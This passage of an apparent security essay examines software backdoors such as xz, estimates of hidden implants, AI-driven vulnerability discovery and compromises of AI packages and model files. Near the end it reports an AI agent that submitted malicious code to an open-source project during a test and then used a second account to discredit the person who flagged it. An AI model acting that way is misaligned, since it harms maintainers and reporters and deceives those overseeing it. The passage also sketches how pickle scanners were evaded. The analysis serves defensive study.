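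Automated risk scores have a similar problem with hindsight. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives xz the maximum score for how much important Debian packages depend on it, and a fairly high one for how easily a newcomer could gain power in the project. Both scores seem right, but many small projects would probably look equally risky, and a warning that applies to hundreds of legitimate projects wouldn't have given anyone a reason to investigate Jia Tan.

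Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) report the best measured results in *Not In My Git Yard*. Their tool, Lily, runs a new version of a program on varied inputs for ten minutes and records which types of request it makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm when an input produces a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce with the same input.

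In repeated trials on 13 programs, Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of runs that checked a single change and 83% of runs that checked a whole release. On harmless code, it raised false alarms in 0.2% of single-change runs and 4.3% of whole-release runs. A distribution that checked 1,000 harmless releases could therefore expect about 43 false alarms, which seems manageable, especially because Lily narrows the suspicious code down to a few lines.

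The trials used mostly artificial backdoors and did not include xz. It would have been a much harder test, because a tool that tries varied inputs has practically no chance of guessing the attacker's key. Kokkonis and colleagues reply that code no test can reach may itself attract attention. They suggest this is why Jia Tan turned off ifunc in Google's automated tests in 2023. Google accepted the change because it came from a recognised maintainer.

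### Testing reviewers with flawed patches

These arguments about safeguards all start from an attack whose details are known. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to test human review directly by sending small patches under false names to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each patch was meant to fix a minor problem while introducing a vulnerability. The researchers planned to reveal the flaw before anyone merged the patch.

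"On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits", a paper based on an experiment with Linux kernel maintainers, concluded that deliberately flawed patches could get past reviewers. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board investigated in 2021 and disagreed. Of the five patches it identified, maintainers had rejected or ignored four. They had accepted the other, but it was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood the code they meant to break.

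Four flawed patches are far too few to measure how well review works. Even if reviewers had caught the flaws in all four, the result would rule out only a failure rate above about 53% at the usual 5% significance level. An ignored patch also shouldn't count as caught, because someone as patient as Jia Tan would have sent it again, or spent a year building enough of a reputation to get it reviewed.

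The experiment caused an uproar when kernel developers learned of it. The researchers had used volunteers' time without asking them, although the university had decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects. In April 2021, after more poor patches arrived from the same university, a senior kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, stopped accepting its contributions. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

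The clean-up produced more useful evidence than the experiment. Kernel developers rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found faults in 64 of them, about 15%. Later changes had already corrected 25 of these, but 39 still needed correction. Nobody showed that any were malicious, and most were probably honest mistakes, but all had passed review in one of the most closely watched open-source projects, which had far more reviewers than xz.

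### How people found other implants

Other implants show how often discovery is accidental. In the table, a find is systematic if somebody was checking for tampering or looking for security flaws, and accidental if an unrelated symptom led to it.

| Implant | Dwell time | Manner of discovery | Type of find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2003 | About a day; never released | Automatic comparison with the main copy of the code | Systematic |
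| UnrealIRCd chat server, 2009–10 | About seven months | Developers noticed that someone had replaced the download | Unclear |
| ProFTPD, 2010, and vsFTPd, 2011 | Several days each | Manual inspection and chance | Mixed |
| Juniper firewalls, 2012–15 | More than three years | Internal code review | Systematic |
| Webmin server tool, 2018–19 | More than a year | Researcher looking for vulnerabilities | Systematic |
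| event-stream, 2018 | About six weeks | Developer traced an odd warning message | Accidental |
| PHP's code server, 2021 | Hours; never released | Developers reviewing recent changes | Systematic |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | Slow logins and memory errors | Accidental |
| tj-actions, 2025 | About a day | Monitoring tool flagged unexpected network traffic | Systematic |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | About two hours | Automated scanner; also a build that failed | Mixed |

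Automation has helped catch backdoor attempts on widely used projects, so Kokkonis and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that only luck and manual review stopped the known ones. An automatic check caught the Linux attempt more than twenty years ago, and automated monitoring helped expose both 2025 cases, which involved a software build tool and a group of very popular JavaScript packages.

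But most of the malicious code that was found quickly came from an outsider who had broken into a server or stolen someone's account. In those cases the legitimate developers can recognize that a change isn't theirs. The attackers on PHP even put developers' names on their changes, and the project removed the code within hours.

In both the event-stream and xz attacks, the attacker was a legitimate maintainer. The creator of event-stream, a JavaScript package, had handed it over to a volunteer who offered to help. The volunteer added another package, which later received code to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet program. A developer found the code because it used an outdated encryption function and caused a warning. Both takeovers were discovered through an unrelated symptom that a more careful attacker could have avoided. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are the closest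 match for the threat Schneier describes, and they support his view.

Juniper specialised in network security and kept its code closed, yet its own review still took more than three years to find the implant. The researcher who found the hole in Webmin published it as an ordinary vulnerability, and the developers later worked out that an intruder had planted it. Some implants may have been recorded as mistakes because nobody investigated their origin.

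Like the earlier table of three cases, this one includes only what has been found, so its dwell times are shorter than those of implants in general. An implant from 2020 that stays hidden for ten years won't appear in such a table until 2030. At the end of 2026, no implant from 2025 can have a recorded dwell time of more than two years, even if most implants from that year stay hidden for longer.

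## Estimating how many flaws and implants remain unfound

The number of implants still hidden depends on the detection probability p, the chance that somebody has publicly found a given implant by a given date. If people have publicly found half of all implants, there should be about one hidden implant for each known one. If they have found one in ten, there should be about nine.

### From known implants to hidden ones

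For any p, k known implants suggest about k(1 − p)/p hidden ones. The derivation has four steps:

1. Attackers plant implants independently of one another, at a steady average rate. The number planted in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, unconnected events. Call its average λ.
2. Each implant has the same chance p of discovery, whatever happens to the others. On average, λp implants become known and λ(1 − p) stay hidden. In a Poisson model these two numbers are independent, so the known implants are informative about the hidden ones only because they help to estimate λ.
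3. Nobody knows λ, so the calculation starts from a scale-free prior, the assumption that λ is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. After k discoveries, the average estimate of λ is k/p.
4. Multiplying this by 1 − p, the share that stays hidden, gives k(1 − p)/p.

The xz attack is the only publicly known case of a trusted maintainer putting a backdoor into core free software, so k = 1 for implants of that kind.

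| Detection probability (p) | Expected hidden implants | Chance that there are none | Upper limit, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 10% | 28 |

The ranges are wide because they rest on one case, and the prior matters about as much as that case. A flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally likely, changes the formula to (k + 1)(1 − p)/p and doubles every estimate in the second column. For a kind of implant with no known cases, the scale-free prior gives an estimate of zero hidden implants whatever p is, which is unreasonable if nobody can detect that kind.

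The xz case doesn't reveal p, because the chance of seeing exactly one known case is λp × e^(−λp), which depends only on the product of λ and p. Suppose attackers plant an average of two backdoors and defenders find half of them, or attackers plant an average of ten and defenders find a tenth. In both situations the average number of known cases is one, and the chance of exactly one is 37%. With the scale-free prior, the number of known implants alone shouldn't change anyone's opinion of p, whether that number is one or ten.

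This is why the same catch supports both readings. Schneier believes many people must have tried, so a single discovery suggests to him a low detection rate. Someone who thinks such campaigns are rare will see one attempt and one catch. Each conclusion follows from the assumed number of attempts.

Uncertainty about p leaves open both very small and very large numbers of hidden implants. If every value of p from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, the chance of at least n hidden implants is 1/(n + 1). That gives an even chance that xz was the only implant, a 10% chance of nine or more others, and a 1% chance of 99 or more. The average is infinite because very small values of p imply enormous numbers, so any finite estimate of the average depends mostly on the smallest value of p assumed to be plausible.

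The most dangerous assumption is that all implants are equally easy to find. Suppose half are noisy, with a 90% chance of discovery, and half are quiet, with a 10% chance. People would then find 50% overall, leaving one hidden implant for each known one. But nine in ten of the known implants would be noisy, so someone who estimated the overall chance of discovery from how people found them would get 82% and conclude that there were only 0.2 hidden implants for each known one. Any argument based on how Freund found the xz backdoor could underestimate the number of hidden implants in the same way.

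The other assumptions are also doubtful. A patient group may run several campaigns at once, in which case hidden implants come in clusters. And p rises with an implant's age, so one from last year is less likely to be known already than one from 2015.

### Counting frogs and counting flaws

Biologists have long estimated the size of populations they can't see. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) suggests applying two of their methods to software and explains both using the example of frogs in a pond.

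Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two searches. A biologist marks and releases 41 frogs, and a week later catches 62, of which 6 have marks. Since about a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the frogs in the pond, which gives an estimate of 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs. Geer recommends a version corrected for small samples, (42 × 63 / 7) − 1, which gives 377. Estimates based on so few marked frogs are fragile. With one more marked frog in the second catch, the simple formula would have given 363, and with one fewer, 508.

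In software, the frogs correspond to flaws and the two catches to the results of two separate searches. Comparing the catches also gives p, the probability that the first one detected a given frog. Of the 62 frogs in the second catch, 6 were also in the first, so p was about 10%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the size of the population, which makes the method attractive for hidden implants.

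The removal method works without marks. The biologist catches 78 frogs and takes them away, then hunts again for the same length of time and catches 57. The second catch is 27% smaller, which suggests that the first hunt removed 27% of the frogs. The pond therefore held an estimated 78² / (78 − 57), or about 290, frogs at the start, and about 155 remain after both hunts.

Geer wanted to settle whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, a question Schneier had asked in 2014. Repairing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has six thousand. A long series of patches is a kind of removal experiment, and if patches keep coming at the same rate year after year, the flaws are probably dense. Geer knew of nobody who had used these methods to estimate the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, though software engineers had used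 them for design errors since the early 1990s.

Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* applies capture-recapture to the bugs found by a company's own engineers and by outside researchers. In its invented example, the engineers find 40 bugs, the outsiders find 20, and 4 are on both lists. The article's formula gives a total of 200, although the article mistakenly reports 100. It limits the method to known kinds of bugs, because nobody can estimate how many flaws belong to a class nobody has thought of. The method would therefore not work for a new kind of implant.

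Both methods assume a stable population in which every member is equally easy to catch. Software doesn't meet these assumptions. Developers add new code between searches, and they fix the flaws found in the first search, so the second can't find them again. Geer adds that the most skilled finders don't talk about what they find.

Differences in how hard flaws are to find cause the largest error, and they make the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones. Two independent searches each find half of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones, so each finds 59. About 25 flaws will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives 59 × 59 / 25, or about 139 flaws, when there are 1,000. The estimate covers little more than the easy flaws. Two teams that use the same tool will also produce an estimate that is too low, because their findings overlap more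 than those of independent teams would. Teams that deliberately look in different places overlap less, which makes the estimate too high.

Geer describes a partial remedy from a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who simulated design reviews. They suggested grouping faults by difficulty and estimating each group separately, provided that more than one reviewer finds some of the same faults in each group. Implants can't currently meet that condition because few are known, and once someone exposes one, everyone else hears about it and can no longer find it independently.

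### How often two people find the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured overlap for ordinary vulnerabilities by collecting records from four projects and counting how often two parties had separately reported the same flaw. They used only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, where they also included flaws of medium severity.

| Software | Flaws in the sample | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
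|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper counted some Chrome duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated, and others that the same person had filed more than once. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the error soon after publication and withdrew a claim about the National Security Agency's own stock of vulnerabilities, which they had based on a thought experiment.

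The true rates are probably higher. Someone who finds a flaw after the repair is public has little reason to report it, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the repair, which can be as short as a week for an open-source project. Projects also don't always record a second report. Heartbleed, the best-known double discovery in the field, is missing from the data because OpenSSL's records credit only Neel Mehta. OpenSSL had only two recorded duplicates among 57 flaws, so its real rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 12%.

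Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied how long a flaw stays unknown to the public when somebody already knows about it and keeps it secret, which is closer to the problem of hidden implants. Working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, they obtained records of more than 200 vulnerabilities that a private group had found and withheld between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock.

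RAND's two main results are hard to reconcile. If outsiders had a constant 5.7% chance per year of finding each flaw, they would find 44% of them within ten years. If the average life is 6.9 years and the risk is constant, they would find about 77%. With these values of p, the formula gives about 1.3 hidden flaws for each known one after ten years in the first case and 0.3 in the second. This range would be reassuring for implants if they were no harder to find than mistakes.

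Logan Brown, who ran a company that sells undisclosed vulnerabilities, disagreed about the lifetimes. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that in his experience the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. His customers use what they buy, which may expose a flaw sooner. A later RAND report found public sources of little help because they lack precise dates and record vulnerabilities in different ways.

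Herr and his co-authors attributed most of the difference between their rates and RAND's to data and method. They counted pairs of people who reported the same flaw to its developers, while RAND compared one secretive group with everyone else. In her part of *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a conference presentation with Herr and others, Ablon gave two possible explanations for a low overlap. Vulnerabilities may be so dense that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing a single flaw achieves little. Or they may be hard to find, so that a fix removes a flaw few others would have found anyway.

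Heartbleed seems to point the other way, because two teams found it within two weeks. Each search found one flaw, and it was the same one, so capture-recapture estimates that OpenSSL had one flaw in total, which nobody would believe. The timing is more informative. Mehta found the flaw 737 days after its release, and it was disclosed 17 days later. If discoveries had come at a steady rate of about one every 737 days, the chance of a second one in those 17 days would have been about 2%.

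The two discoveries were probably not a coincidence, since encryption software was getting unusual attention in the spring of 2014. The double discovery is good evidence that Heartbleed had become easy to find by then, but not that it was easy to find in 2012, or that two searchers would have looked for a flaw in a library that was getting less attention. People also remember Heartbleed's discovery partly because it was made twice, so it can't serve as a typical case.

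### A stronger search

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in about a month of testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

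The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and prompted the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at a flaw and ran the program to test the guess. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

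The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers tell each other which pieces of a message have arrived by reporting a range, and OpenBSD's code checked the end of that range but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so far away that a subtraction overflowed, which made the code treat one number as both too low and too high. The code then wrote to an address that didn't exist, and the machine crashed. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it repeatedly this way.

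The flawed OpenBSD code was 27 years old. Willison checked its age in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) by finding the fix in OpenBSD's public history and looking up the age of the surrounding lines. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Another flaw had survived for 16 years in the video library FFmpeg, even though FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs. To trigger it, an attacker had to divide a video frame into 65,536 slices, while normal frames have a handful. A fuzzer that varies ordinary videos at random is very unlikely to try that, but someone reading the code who notices that it uses 65,535 to mean "no slice" can work out the trigger.

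Some of the advance is not unique to Mythos. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security gave two publicly available models the file containing one of the published flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD. Each model identified the flaw in all three attempts. The test skipped much of the work because somebody had already picked the right file, but an attacker could have a public model check a program file by file.

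The pessimists were right, then, that many accidental flaws remained unfound, at least in old, well-tested programs. Firefox gives a rough idea of how much earlier searches had missed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. If the two versions had mostly the same flaws, the older model had found less than a tenth of what the two searches found together.

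In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2, describes a similar experience. He says that early in the year he had fixed all the bugs found by an OpenAI bug-finding service. In the autumn he signed up for Anthropic's free scanner, which sent him 372 more reports, and he spotted no false positives among them. The removal method assumes that both searches are equally thorough and that the second finds fewer flaws. When the second search is much better than the first, the formula can give a negative number of flaws.

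Overlap between bug reports has risen sharply, which supports the optimists. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people now report maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, more than once. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said that cases of two people finding the same bug now occurred daily, which had never happened before. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that reports had grown from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. But another participant in the mailing-list discussion had reported about a dozen bugs to one large project and heard of no duplicates.

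If the searches were independent, a third would be very encouraging, because it would mean that people were finding a large share of the flaws that exist. But Linus Torvalds complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. These searches are more like one big search than many separate ones, and their overlap is weak evidence about flaws that the shared tools can't detect. Linux has since changed its rules so that people must report AI-found bugs in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. People on such mailing lists reason that if several defenders have found a flaw with a common tool, attackers probably have too.

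### Found but not repaired

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for using Mythos on important software before models of similar ability become common. By late May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes the latest totals on its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

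| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94%. But the confirmed total includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic also lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many of its reports duplicated its own earlier findings.

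The evidence for the model's severity ratings is weaker. In an early check of 198 reports, Anthropic's contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model 89% of the time. Maintainers gave lower ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among findings rated by both, the model called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also noticed that the dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202. Earlier, in June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that outsiders had to take it on trust. Neither doubts that the model finds real vulnerabilities.

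The low repair rate has several causes. Reviewers can't keep up with the candidates, and Anthropic holds back most findings until somebody has checked them. Volunteers then have to write, test and release a repair, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Some repairs may also be missing from the count, because maintainers don't always announce them. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it. This is another sign that separate searches find the same flaws. It also suggests that delay is risky, because an attacker could have found those flaws in the meantime too.

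Filtering bug reports before they reach maintainers would help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. AI can also write the repairs, but only about half of the AI-written patches studied by the security researcher Keith Hoodlet and his co-authors worked (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*). Even a good repair may not reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) covers cases in which developers corrected a flaw in a project's main code but left it in the released versions.

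The strain extends well beyond Anthropic's projects. By 13 November 2026, people had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, more than double the total for all of 2025. Hendrix and Faler (2026) also report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. In the same month, outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority suggested that companies were patching so fast that they broke things.

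A public fix also gives attackers a clue, as it probably did with Log4Shell. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn such clues into working attacks, so keeping a flaw secret while developers prepare a release no longer gives them much time. A higher detection probability can therefore make users less safe in the short run, because flaws that nobody knew about become known to several people before anyone has fixed them. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzing, but think the transition may be rough.

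### What the searches reveal about implants

None of the findings Anthropic has published is labelled an implant. They are ordinary mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, failing to check a certificate properly or letting someone skip a login. Anthropic publishes details only after giving maintainers time to respond, and by November reviewers had looked at only about a sixth of the candidates, so an implant could still be among the unpublished findings or the unreviewed candidates.

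An implant could also be on the published list without being recognized as one. Reviewers check whether a flaw is real and how serious it is, but they have no particular reason to ask why somebody wrote the code that way. One of the flaws, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge certificates and so pose as a bank or an email provider. The maker of a backdoor would want that ability, though there is no evidence that anyone planted the flaw. If AI-assisted repairs remove disguised implants along with the mistakes, the number of hidden implants will fall without changing the number of known ones.

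*An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, which rated 66 important Debian packages, reported no backdoor either. In the clearest recent case linking AI and implants, an AI agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during a security test in July 2026. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old, noticed and warned the maintainer, and that the agent then used a second account to discredit him.

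Finding no implants would be strong evidence if the searches were good at spotting them. Let s be the chance that the new search exposes any given hidden implant. An implant now stays hidden only if both the old defences and the new search miss it, so the overall detection probability becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s). Suppose p was 10% before, so that the single xz case implied nine hidden implants. If the new search has covered all the relevant software and found nothing, the estimate falls as follows:

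| Chance that the new search exposes an implant (s) | Hidden implants still expected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 |
| 10% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.1 |

A pessimist would have to give up most of their pessimism if s were 50%, but Project Glasswing would hardly matter to the argument if s were 1%. The model is very good at finding mistakes, but that doesn't mean s is high.

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, which they chose partly because a checking tool can easily confirm that the program performed an illegal operation. A well-made backdoor needn't do anything illegal. It can be a working feature that responds to one person's key, so the search would have to recognise that the feature doesn't belong there. The model may be able to do this because it reads code as well as running it. But the xz backdoor was compiled code inside test files, which a search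 that goes through source files one by one might never open.

The number of mistakes is also a poor guide to the number of implants. Mistakes increase with the amount of code and the difficulty of the work, while implants depend on how many people want access to a component and how easily they can get a change accepted. Discovering that OpenBSD had dozens more flaws than anyone knew doesn't make it more likely that somebody planted one, and might make it slightly less likely. If, as Corbet suggested, attackers have preferred ordinary vulnerabilities to backdoors, having many mistakes to exploit has been a reason not to plant anything. By the same logic, using AI to remove those mistakes would make implants more attractive.

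Researchers could measure s by planting harmless test implants in copies of real programs, running the search, and counting how many it exposes. The test implants would serve the same purpose as marked frogs in a population count. Kokkonis and colleagues tested their own detection tool in a similar way. Anthropic's dashboard includes no such figure for Mythos. The result would still depend on how well the researchers imitate a real attacker, who has months to hide one implant and needs only that one to go undetected.

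Someone who planted a backdoor in 2015 could prepare for the tools of that time, but not for a model that reads a whole operating system for $20,000. Someone planting one now can run the same kind of model on it first and keep changing the code until the model finds nothing wrong. AI searches are therefore most likely to expose old implants, and if several more years of searching turn up none, that will be strong evidence against Schneier's belief that earlier operations succeeded.

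## Implants found in shared AI software and datasets

AI systems run on the same operating systems and encryption libraries as other software, so an implant in either would reach them too. They also have shared components of their own. Developers train models with a few large libraries such as PyTorch, and use packages such as LiteLLM to connect their programs to models from many companies. They download finished models from hosting sites, mainly Hugging Face, and train new ones on public datasets of text and images. Much of the code is in Python and comes from PyPI, a public index where anyone can upload a package.

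### Compromised packages

In late December 2022, somebody uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) already used a package of that name from PyTorch's own site. The standard installer gives PyPI priority, so for about five days it fetched the uploaded copy instead. PyTorch found that this copy could send SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder to an outside server. The stable releases never used it. PyTorch said when it had learned of the package, but not how. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud-security company, the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

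In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, an image-recognition package with 61 million downloads. They proposed a change to the project and hid a command in the proposal's branch name, which the project's automated tools ran. The next two releases installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google Colab, a service that lends out computing power, banned some of these users for suspected abuse, which helped expose the attack. The first infected release had been available for about twelve hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*. Two more infected releases followed on 7 December. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces them to an upload key that the project had not revoked.

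LiteLLM lets programs use more than 100 language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP published two infected versions of it, thirteen minutes apart. The group had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically, and used it to get LiteLLM's upload key. The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

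A fault in the malicious code in LiteLLM gave it away. The second version included a file that Python runs every time it starts. That file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and the copies multiplied until they crashed a machine at FutureSearch, an AI research company, where a code editor add-on had fetched the new version. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the multiplying copies as a bug in the malware. Willison's *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon, the engineer who found the malware, used the AI model Claude to confirm his finding, and that Claude also suggested whom to contact at PyPI.

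The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought that a more careful attacker "could have been undetected for many days or weeks", as quoted in weihaoqu's *litellm Supply Chain Attack*. Trend Micro, a security company, also credited the discovery to "a sloppy hacker". People made the same argument about Freund's slow logins, but this time it can be partly tested. Keys stolen through Trivy also let malware into another package, Telnyx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) doesn't mention a crash there. It credits trusted reporters, whose warnings can trigger an automatic quarantine. They raised the alarm after 1 hour 45 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package after 3 hours 42 minutes. The reporters had a head start if they already knew about LiteLLM. Even so, Karpathy's "weeks" looks too pessimistic for this kind of malware in a popular package.

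Accounts differ on how long the infected LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes. An analysis of download records cited in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) used a 46-minute window and counted 46,996 downloads. PyPI's figures of 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads are probably the most reliable, since it runs the index and imposed the quarantine itself.

Removing the package didn't undo the theft. In August the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build systems. CloudSEK cautioned that it had reconstructed these figures and that others should check them, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that a second firm supported the estimate after examining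 the stolen files, and that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some of the stolen keys still worked after nearly five months. Many operators also patched Heartbleed without ever replacing their keys.

LiteLLM brought in outside auditors after March, but another attacker got in that autumn. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the break-in to a master key that the project had accidentally made public on 27 May. The team soon removed the file containing the key and noted that it needed to revoke the key, but never did. On 10 October someone used the key to gain control of the project's code, and eleven days later published an infected release.

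LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that it had relaxed this rule the same week to get fixes out faster, so access stolen from two engineers was enough. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the release 26 minutes after it appeared, but for eleven days nobody had noticed an intruder with full control of the project. A more patient attacker could have used that time to add something subtler.

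Several similar cases occurred in 2026. Machine Herald (2026) cites a report that infected versions of PyTorch Lightning, which simplifies training with PyTorch, were available for 42 minutes. In May, according to LiteLLM, an attack on more than 170 JavaScript packages also reached the Python package of the AI company Mistral. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that in October a self-spreading program got into a package from Tensorlake, which provides infrastructure for AI applications. In November, attackers published two infected versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) lists eight security firms that had reported on the attack by the next day.

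| Compromise | Reach | Time until removal | Manner of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly builds, December 2022 | Linux users of test versions | About five days | Not public |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Package with 61 million downloads | About 12 hours for the first release | Users banned from Google Colab |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | More than 119,000 downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes | Faulty malware crashed a machine |
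| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | 1 hour 43 minutes | Report from a security researcher |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | Not public | About a day at most | Reports from security firms |

In the largest recent case, which wasn't specific to AI, a self-spreading program got into more than 400 JavaScript packages in August (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*).

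All of these attackers sought quick gains. Where their method is known, they broke into a project or stole its keys, except in the torchtriton upload. None is known to have spent years earning a maintainer's trust, as Jia Tan did. Malware that steals everything within minutes does not need to stay hidden, and it has to contact an outside server, which scanners can detect. The short times in the table therefore suggest that this kind of theft is likely to be detected, but they provide very little evidence about a backdoor that stays inactive until its maker uses it.

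### Malicious model files

A model file should contain only numbers, but many PyTorch models come in a format called pickle, which can also contain instructions that Python runs when it opens the file. Loading a stranger's model can therefore be as risky as running a stranger's program. This kind of implant is code stored alongside the model's numbers, and it does not depend on what the model has learned.

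In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that carried harmful code, though some may have been researchers' experiments. One gave a remote machine control of the computer that loaded it. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two models that had got past Hugging Face's scanner. Their pickle files, which contain instructions that Python runs in order, had been deliberately broken. The harmful instructions were at the start, so they ran before Python reached the error, but the scanner failed to flag the damaged files. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report.

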